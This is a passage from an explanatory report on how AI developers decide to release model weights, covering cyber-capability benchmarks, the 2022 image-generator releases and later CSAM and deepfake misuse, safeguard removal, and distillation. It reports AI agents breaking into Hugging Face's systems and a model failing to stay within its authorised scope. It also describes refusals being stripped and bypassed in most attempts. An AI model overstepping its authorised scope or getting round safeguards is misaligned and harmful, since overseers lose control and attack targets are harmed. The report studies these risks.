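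In that case, though, missing test results had made open models' lag look longer than it was. Epoch AI warned that it had not yet scored several newer open-weight models. Its later table gives Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, 145.81 points and o3 a revised 147.27. If those scores are close enough to count as a match, the lag was only about three months.

**Averages across different skills.** A combined score can hide how well a model does at the skill that worries defenders most, as GLM-5.3 shows. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, marginally ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. At turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, far behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%. Averaging the two skills would give 69% against 81%, which understates the gap in building attacks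 and wrongly suggests that GLM-5.3 also trails at finding flaws.

Averages can also hide sudden progress on one skill. In July 2026 Dennison said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building attacks, and Kimi K3's failure to run its own code on any of the 41 Chrome flaws supported this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily account for that difference. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, then released them four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

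The comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) use it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* to argue that models like Mythos Preview have now reached malicious users. ExploitBench is also public, so Z.ai could have trained for it. But GLM-5.3 made progress on a private Anthropic test too. It took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

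GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest closed models, which in July could already exploit about half of the Chrome flaws to run their own code. For a browser maker, however, the relevant change was that an open-weight model released in August completed dozens of attacks, after none had completed any in July. An average lag of four or six months would have given little warning of this change.

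## How competition opened image generators in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI let a few hundred people try DALL-E 2, a model that makes realistic pictures from a written description. Four and a half months later, anyone with a good gaming graphics card could download a similar model, Stable Diffusion, from the startup Stability AI. The developers announced nearly every step as they took it, so the episode is useful for learning to tell race pressure from other causes.

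These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. To make a picture, they start from random noise and remove it step by step until they have an image that fits the description. Stable Diffusion does most of this processing on a compressed version of the image, which is why it runs on home computers.

| Date in 2022 | Developer | Who gained access | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI | About 400 people | No commercial use; no sharing of realistic faces |
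| 18 May | OpenAI | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Unchanged |
| May | Google | Nobody outside the company; it described its Imagen model in a paper | None needed |
| 12 July | Midjourney | Anyone who signed up | Keyword blocks and a code of conduct |
| 20 July | OpenAI | A million people, by invitation | Commercial use allowed |
| Mid-August | Stability AI | Just over 1,000 researchers, who got the weights | Research use |
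| 22 August | Stability AI | Everyone, with the weights | Commercial use allowed; filter that users can adjust |
| About 20 September | OpenAI | No change | Uploads of real faces allowed, with consent |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Anyone who signed up | Unchanged |

When a company takes a step a few days after another company does, it has often been planning that step for months or has just fixed whatever was holding it back, even though the step looks like a reaction.

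### A cautious preview and a model Google kept

OpenAI restricted DALL-E 2 on outside advice. In February 2022 it asked 23 external researchers to look for flaws in the model, and one of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI also asked the first users not to share realistic images with faces while it worked on the model's biases (Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022).

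Competition seems to have influenced the timing of the preview. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of its researchers were excited to get the model out "because they were seeing that others were catching up". This is the most direct evidence of race pressure at any step in the sequence, because it comes from inside the company. But Brundage was describing how some researchers felt, not how managers decided. Race pressure may explain why OpenAI showed the model in April, but it doesn't explain why only 400 people could use it.

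OpenAI expected the preview to affect its rivals too. It warned in its risk document that even a harmless demonstration could lead others to invest more in the technology.

Google's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a simple race. In May its researchers described Imagen, which beat DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of image quality (7.27 against 10.39, where lower is better) and in side-by-side comparisons by human raters, but Google did not release the code or a public demonstration. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) cited the risks of harassment and misinformation. It also reported that the model tended to depict people with lighter skin and match professions to gender stereotypes, and that an audit of one of its training sets had found pornography and racist slurs.

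Google also had more to lose from a scandal than a startup did, because it had a large search and advertising business, so its stated reasons for withholding the model may not have been the only ones. Whatever its reasons, having a strong rival did not make Google release the model.

Google still published much of Imagen's method. The paper describes the model's design, the size of each part and the chips used to train it, and names a public collection of 400 million captioned images as part of the training data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits insights from both DALL-E 2 and Imagen. Competition for scientific credit can spread know-how even when every company involved withholds its weights.

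### Midjourney opens, then OpenAI invites a million people

Midjourney, a small San Francisco company, announced its open beta on 12 July. Its chief executive, David Holz, first let everyone in for 24 hours to test the servers, and then opened sign-up fully, Vice reports. New users got about 25 free requests before they had to pay. Vice found few protections beyond blocked keywords and a list of forbidden content. Midjourney needed paying customers and DALL-E was its obvious competitor, but Holz's message mentioned only the servers, so server capacity explains the date at least as well as competition does.

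Eight days later, OpenAI began inviting a million people to use DALL·E "over the coming weeks" (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). At its May pace of 1,000 people a week, inviting that many would have taken 19 years.

OpenAI must have planned its paid service before Midjourney opened. The eight days between Midjourney's opening and OpenAI's launch were very little time to set one up, and Vice reported before the launch that OpenAI had recently asked its testers what they would pay. Midjourney's opening could still have moved the launch by days. Midjourney's growth during its closed test may also have influenced OpenAI's plan, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

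Money and server capacity explain much of the jump in user numbers. Michigan Public (2022) reports that during the preview OpenAI limited users to 50 images a day to reduce the strain on its servers. Once OpenAI charged for extra images, new users could bring in revenue as well as costs. OpenAI later wrote that charging had "enabled" it to take on more than a million people.

OpenAI also said its safeguards had improved. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes more accurate filters and better monitoring, and says these gave the company confidence to invite more users. Some data supported this. By May, OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, Jang reports. That is at most 1.5 confirmed violations per 10,000 images. But OpenAI had chosen many of these users and had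 asked them not to share realistic faces, so the figure was a poor guide to how a million strangers would behave.

Competition for customers better explains why OpenAI dropped its ban on commercial use in July. Customers had told the company they wanted to illustrate books and design games, and Midjourney was already offering commercial terms. The two companies also competed on price. DALL-E 2 cost about 3.3 cents an image and Midjourney's basic plan about 1.3 cents. In *A.I.-Generated Art*, Schultz (2022) found several DALL-E users who said they would switch.

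Allowing people to sell their pictures did little to make deepfakes easier, however, because OpenAI kept the restrictions that mattered most for misuse. At this stage it still rejected uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

Sources disagree about which company opened its image generator first in July, which matters because only the later one could have been reacting to the other. The Decoder's *Midjourney* reports that Midjourney was "following suit" after OpenAI, perhaps because the article covers a new version of the model that came out late in the month. The list of milestones in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts OpenAI's beta in June, although the company's launch announcement is dated 20 July. Anyone relying on either source would conclude that Midjourney had copied OpenAI. Announcements published on the day are safer evidence than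 later summaries, even a company's summary of its own history.

### Stability AI publishes the weights

In mid-August Stability AI gave the weights of Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers and promised a public release "soon", according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The public release came on 22 August, the date of the chief executive's post reproduced in PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022). Because the company had announced both stages in advance, nothing a rival did in August can explain the public release.

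It is less clear whether competition led Stability AI to publish the weights at all. The company entered the market when OpenAI and Midjourney already had customers, and free weights were a way to get noticed. On the day it published them, it also opened DreamStudio, its own hosted service, to the public. Its next news post announced $101 million in funding for open-source AI.

The people who built the model would probably have wanted to publish its weights even without a commercial rival. Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich, a German university, led the work, which extended a method they had already published. LAION, the organisation that assembled the training images, described its mission as "100% open. 100% free." Competition better explains why a company supplied them with a cluster of 4,000 high-end chips.

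The release came with two safeguards. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that makes users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a filter that removes unwanted images by default but that users could adjust. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) contrasts the release with DALL-E, writing that Stability AI "released the whole thing." The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it at home, where nobody could enforce either safeguard.

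Free access also changed how much people used the model. Even before the public release, 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day with Stable Diffusion, or 170 each. In late September, DALL-E's 1.5 million users made about 2 million a day, or 1.3 each. Testers are keener than ordinary users, but the gap is so wide that the number of users alone is a poor guide to how many images a model produces.

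### OpenAI loosens its rules in September

About four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI began letting DALL-E 2 users upload and edit pictures of real faces if they had the consent of anyone shown. DALL-E 2 had previously rejected such pictures to prevent deepfakes, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). OpenAI said better detection had made the change safe, and it gave examples of people who needed the feature, including a reconstructive surgeon who showed patients possible results, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*.

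Creative Bloq wrote that demand from users and less cautious rivals such as Stable Diffusion were probably a big influence too. This is a journalist's guess, but it fits the circumstances. OpenAI relaxed the restriction that customers could most easily avoid by switching to Stable Diffusion, soon after they became able to switch. Many users had also found ways around the ban, so it protected fewer people than it seemed to. Competition explains this change better than any of OpenAI's other changes to its rules on misuse, though OpenAI may have been right about its filters.

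The end of the waiting list on 28 September is weaker evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI again cited stronger filters, and it had already let in 1.5 million people, half a million more than it had promised in July. Open sign-up was the obvious next stage, and OpenAI would very likely have reached it without Stable Diffusion, though perhaps some weeks later. In November OpenAI let other companies build DALL-E into their products, and by then more than 3 million people were using DALL-E, according to *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (OpenAI, 2022).

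Because OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights, it could still have banned face uploads again the next day if people had abused them.

### The misuse that followed

People soon used downloadable models to make sexual images of children. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, June 2023), a paper from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection charity Thorn, found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files shared in the online communities it sampled. But that share had been rising since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released. The timing suggests that the release contributed, though it can't show which model people used.

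The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, published larger counts in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). In one month, users of a dark-web forum posted 20,254 AI-generated images. IWF analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. When the IWF returned to the forum in 2024, it found another 3,512 criminal images.

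AI-generated abuse videos came later than images and grew faster. The IWF counted 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Much of this increase must come from better video models, which did not exist in 2022, and some may come from analysts looking harder, so the events of that summer can't account for all of it.

For adults, the best count is of models rather than images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, covers two large hosting sites. It found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each adapted to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and some of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many variants had labels that suggested sexual use.

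All of these variants were built from the open weights of Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of models from a company founded by former Stability AI employees. Downloads don't measure how many abusive images people made, since one person may download many variants and use few of them. Still, the study is stronger evidence about open models than the IWF's counts are, because it is seldom possible to tell which tool made an image found on a forum.

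The IWF found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, with no chance of detection. Besides the models that Stability AI chose to release, the weights of NovelAI, a commercial image generator, leaked in October 2022.

There is no equivalent figure for closed tools in the same period. OpenAI's low violation rate from May 2022 covers a small, selected group and counts every kind of forbidden content. The IWF's figures cover forums that exist for abuse, so a ratio of the two would be meaningless. Some of the difference in protection also came from company policy rather than openness, since Midjourney kept its weights private but checked far less than OpenAI did.

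### What carries over to later models

A single developer that is willing to publish can end everyone's time to prepare. Google kept its model private and OpenAI admitted users slowly for three months, but neither decision delayed Stable Diffusion once Stability AI had the chips and the researchers. An observer in June 2022 who looked only at the leaders' behaviour would have expected defenders to have much longer to prepare than they did.

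Competition shouldn't get all the blame for the release of Stable Diffusion's weights only four and a half months after the preview of DALL-E 2. Rivalry probably changed OpenAI's rules, but those changes affected a service that OpenAI still controlled. Nobody knows how much sooner the weights came out because of rivalry, since nobody knows how long the researchers would have waited for computing power without a company eager to enter the market.

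Few groups today could do with a leading language model what Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion. Mostaque put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and a leading model that costs $300 million is 500 times as expensive. In 2022, a university group with one generous backer could catch up with the leader. The groups that publish comparable models now are mostly well-funded companies, which may have different reasons for releasing weights. Their largest models are also too big to run on a home computer.

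The harm is also different, because someone who makes and shares a sexual deepfake has already done the damage, without laboratory work or a long series of steps that could fail. Advance warning was also less useful to defenders. A software company that learns of a new hacking capability can find and fix its own flaws, but people have no similar way to protect their faces from being used in deepfakes. A delay of four and a half months before a hacking model spreads could therefore help defenders much more than the same delay did in 2022.

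Lawmakers had done little to prepare by then. British law already covered realistic synthetic images of child abuse, but Parliament did not make sharing sexual deepfakes of adults a specific offence until the Online Safety Act of 2023. The United States followed with a federal law, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. People who shared deepfakes of adults had little reason to fear prosecution for much of the period the Oxford study covers, so its download counts partly reflect weak laws as well as the availability of free models.

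## Judging why developers release weights today and which safeguards survive

The companies that publish leading language models today spend far more on training than Stability AI did, so they need to benefit somehow from giving the weights away. Most of the ways they can benefit involve competition, but some developers would publish even without it. A release made under competitive pressure may not reduce the time defenders have, because people can often already download an equally good model.

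### What a company gains by publishing weights

The most obvious gain from releasing weights is reach. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to research from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there and American developers for 15.8%.

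Developers whose models are widely used can gain loyal users. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face started from a Chinese model. A business that has adapted a Chinese model such as Qwen and built software around it has a reason to choose the next version too. Some earlier Chinese licences restricted commercial use, but those for current flagship models allow almost any use. The Stanford researchers read this change as a deliberate attempt to win users worldwide.

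Cheap open models put pressure on leading developers' prices. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai's service offered coding ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. A follower with few customers has less to lose from low prices than OpenAI or Anthropic, and it can still earn some money. The Chinese blog FuneralAI notes that American companies that deploy Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.8 Max pay those models' developers.

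Some customers want a model that no foreign company or government can switch off. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. A day later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and complained in its statement, *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, of access "abruptly cut off for non-technical reasons". Z.ai can't have trained and tested the model in a day and had almost certainly already planned to publish the weights, so the restriction mostly gave it a good sales argument.

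A shortage of chips may also lead developers to release weights. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the most powerful chips since October 2022. A company that can't serve users around the world from its own machines can release its weights so that users can run the model on theirs. It would have this reason to release them even without a rival.

### Baidu, OpenAI and Moonshot

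Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the clearest case of rivalry leading a developer to release weights, because it reversed its policy. Its chief executive had publicly argued for closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. The Decoder attributes the change to pressure from successful open models with permissive licences. This is an outsider's explanation, but it is hard to think of a better one. Ernie 4.5 probably did little to spread dangerous capabilities, because anyone could have downloaded DeepSeek's R1 five months earlier.

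OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight release in almost six years. The Stanford researchers see it as a direct response to Chinese competition, writing that DeepSeek's success and later Chinese releases "likely played a pivotal role in expanding the willingness to accept the risks" of open models. The US government also declared open models a strategic asset, but only a month before the release, too late to have prompted the training. Rivalry probably explains why OpenAI released an open model, but the company still withheld the weights of its best model.

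Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days of launching the model in July 2026, but it had already published Kimi K2.6's weights in April, and nearly all leading Chinese models are open. Competition may explain why Moonshot first adopted this policy, while the release of K3 simply continued it. FuneralAI, a humorous blog that doesn't speak for Moonshot, describes the policy as a protracted war in which open models encircle closed ones, and argues that Chinese developers were otherwise certain to lose to rivals with more chips.

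K3 also did the most to extend what people could download, since it went further on cyber tasks than earlier open-weight models. Its developer may have released it without any new pressure from a rival. The clearest evidence of rivalry comes from Baidu's release, which probably mattered little.

K3 alarmed officials in Washington, and parts of the Trump administration looked at ways to restrict advanced Chinese open-weight models inside the United States, according to The State of AI. Officials also considered sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter opposing such restrictions, and no ban followed. FuneralAI suspects that far fewer companies would have defended a closed K3. If so, publishing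 the weights also gave Moonshot some political protection.

### Companies that held back

Competition has not pushed every developer towards openness. Meta had made Llama the best-known family of open-weight models, but in April 2026, Axios reported, it introduced a closed successor, Muse Spark. Qwen had overtaken Llama in downloads by then, so Meta may have decided that it no longer gained much by giving models away. Meta still signed the July letter, and in August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

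Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI accepted this delay while its rivals were releasing new models, so race pressure doesn't always prevent a developer from holding back a model. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it doesn't publish the weights of its flagship models. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how a follower with no comparable product decides whether to publish weights.

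Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is more relevant. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026). It used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and strengthen its controls, then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the permanent limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on access to their most capable hacking models. Z.ai showed real but brief restraint, giving up two weeks of publicity and sales.

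### Why the number of developers matters

A capability can spread even if nobody is racing. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Each scientist estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each may be wrong. If any of them can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The larger the group, the more likely that someone's estimate is far too high, even if all of them mean well and most judge correctly.

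If n AI developers decide independently whether to release a model, and each releases with probability p, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one release is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten developers at 10% each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Lowering the combined chance to 10% would require each developer's probability to be only about 1%.

Competition can raise both numbers in the formula by attracting more developers and giving each of them more reason to publish. If five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing weights, the chance of at least one release is 41%. Doubling the number of developers raises this to 65%, while doubling each one's probability instead raises it to 67%.

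Real developers differ, however, and they don't decide independently. Suppose nine of the ten each have a 1% chance of publishing and the tenth has a 91% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one release is now 92%. If all ten instead follow the same government order, and that order has a 10% chance of permitting publication, the chance of a release is only 10%. The industry average is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a release, and it is more useful to ask which developer is most willing to publish and who could stop it.

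China's government could produce something close to the second case, because one decision to restrict open models could stop many developers at once. The Decoder lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations that openly publish high-performing models, though only a few are near the frontier. The Stanford researchers warn that Beijing's support for open models isn't guaranteed, and that a serious accident or a perceived threat to national security could lead it to restrict them quickly.

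Developers also release weights in response to one another, as Baidu did. This matters more for the next generation of models than for a capability already released, because the first release gives everyone access to that capability, while a company that has switched to releasing weights is more likely to do so again.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that someone who could act alone should consider that others in the same position have not acted. This advice is hard to apply to AI companies. Several companies may keep comparable models closed because they think release is dangerous, or just as easily because they make money by charging for access. The unilateralist's curse also applies only when release does more harm than good. When release is beneficial, having many independent developers makes it less likely that all of them will be too cautious to release.

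### What protection remains in a downloaded model

Users can easily remove a downloaded model's refusals because refusal training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call current safeguards trivial to subvert, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that changing a model's behaviour takes little expertise or money. Most people can simply download a copy that someone else has altered. Kumari reports that when Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals, the model could still perform most of its normal tasks.

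A user may not need to alter the model. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

The US government's test, described in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gave a more mixed result. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose and asked it to build a working attack step by step. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

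The two assessments are compatible. GLM-5.2 detects openly criminal requests, but an attacker can leave out the criminal purpose. CAISI also tested the model with its trained refusals intact and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Z.ai's two weeks of extra work on GLM-5.3 apparently did not solve the problem. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so an independent replication would be useful. Closed models also have similar weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are closed, xAI and Google can at least repair them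 for every user.

Since users can remove refusals, a more informative test measures what a model can do after someone has deliberately trained it for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this kind on gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the model to do as well as it could on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and separately trained it on hacking competitions. In both areas it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. It may have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models already did.

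That is a much better basis for a decision than a count of refusals, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models that people could already download. A developer can pass such a comparison if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, and after ten releases the total increase may be large. The study also used the training methods and tools of 2025, and attackers can apply later ones to the same weights.

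Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did as well as ordinary ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (roughly 450,000 pages) of text about biological threats. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper argues that developers can meaningfully reduce the risks of open weights, and cites the existence of workable methods.

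Filtering has limits too. The models in the study could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt, so a user who finds the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine, can get around part of the protection. GLM-5.2 has about a hundred times as many weights as those models, and a model that large may be able to work out some of what a filter removed. Filtering also looks less promising as a safeguard against hacking. Finding flaws in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing it, so a developer could hardly filter out that knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

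### The defensive case for openness

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows how open weights can help defenders. Its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

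The companies that signed the July letter make a broader argument in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that open weights carry real risks, but they want defenders to have models as strong as the attackers'. They also point out that closed models can fail or suffer break-ins that outsiders can't detect, and that if the world relies on a few such models, a failure in one can do widespread damage. They argue that open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards, and save universities and small companies from paying frontier prices for routine work.

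Reports give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies on the day of publication. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). CBS News gives a total of more than 70. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's page gives more than 270 as of 3 August.

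Many signatories would profit from more open models. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft's cloud service hosts both open and closed models. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed, but they are non-profits with no such stake. OpenAI's support was qualified. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", as Fortune (2026) reports. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, he published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art.

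### How far the defensive case goes

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Developers of closed models could approve incident responders in advance, as they already do for some security customers. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and it may not want to send its passwords to anyone. Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines is therefore sound.

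The incident supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, but it doesn't show that defenders need the weights of every stronger model as soon as it exists. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks and was still good enough for the investigation. Defenders can also use a stronger model before its weights are public. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic chose who got access, and most organisations had to wait for the resulting fixes.

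Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Anthropic's tests suggest that an attacker may need little time and money. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, combined two publicly known flaws, one in Chrome, into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. A defender can use the same model to find flaws just as cheaply, but then has to write, test and install the fixes.

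Amodei replied to the letter in a post for Anthropic. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning American businesses from using them, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He disagrees with the letter about the most dangerous capabilities, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Hugging Face could repair its servers within days, but no open-weight model could make vaccine production nearly that fast.

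Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and other risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that demonstrated safety, not commercial pressure, should determine how openly a developer may release a model. Either rule would take the decision away from the most optimistic developer, but neither is close to being adopted for open weights. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly cover only certain closed models so far, and Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's cooperation, to be effective.

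## How a model is trained on a rival's outputs, and how much it gains

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, makes it cheaper for a follower to build a model about as good as the leader's, which it can then publish. Researchers call the leader's model the teacher and the follower's the student. In experiments, a thousand well-chosen answers have greatly improved a capable student in one subject, while tens of thousands of ordinary ones did little for a weak student's general ability.

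### The procedure, with a small example

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, describe a small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They trained an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on answers from OpenAI's o1 models. The work had four steps:

1. They chose prompts: olympiad-level maths problems with known numerical answers, leaving out proofs and problems that needed a picture.
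2. They sent the problems to the teacher and saved what it wrote.
3. They filtered the answers, keeping about 5,000 good ones in which the teacher checked and corrected its own work. A smaller OpenAI model translated these into Chinese, which gave 10,750 training examples in the two languages together.
4. They trained the student to produce the saved answer whenever it saw the matching problem.

Data on this scale costs little. If each of the 5,375 original answers (half of 10,750) ran to 8,000 tokens, roughly what another model from the same project wrote per competition problem, the set would hold 43 million tokens. At the November 2026 price of Claude Fable 5.2 output, $40 per million tokens, the set would cost about $1,700, plus the cost of any answers the researchers threw away. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a former Alibaba engineer described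 the attraction as getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a", and the teacher gives "fever" 70%, "cough" 20% and "rash" 10%. The student gives the same words 40%, 40% and 20%.

A developer who can see the teacher's percentages can train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v and q(v) is the student's:

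D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

In the example, this is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.18. Training adjusts the student's weights to push the sum towards zero, which it reaches only when the two models' probabilities match for every word.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) set out an influential version of this idea. It has the developer flatten the teacher's probabilities first, because a well-trained network often puts nearly everything on one answer and so reveals little about the others. A network computes a score s for each option and turns the scores into probabilities:

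p(k) = exp(s(k)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

T is called the temperature. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to 63%, 23% and 14%. The student learns from a weighted average of two losses, one for departing from the teacher's flattened probabilities and one for missing the correct answer. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains why the teacher's probabilities help. If the teacher assigns high probability to two labels for a photograph, the student learns that the picture lies near the border between them, which the correct label alone would not show.

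A developer who has only the teacher's text knows that it wrote "fever", but not how close it came to writing "cough". The developer therefore trains the student to make the teacher's tokens more likely, by minimising

L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the teacher's token at position t. In the example, "fever" adds −ln 0.4, or 0.92, to the loss. On this one answer, the loss keeps falling until the student gives "fever" 100%, which overshoots the teacher's 70%. The student learns the right proportions only from many answers, some of which have "cough" or "rash" instead. Text can therefore teach the same thing as probabilities, but it takes far more of it.

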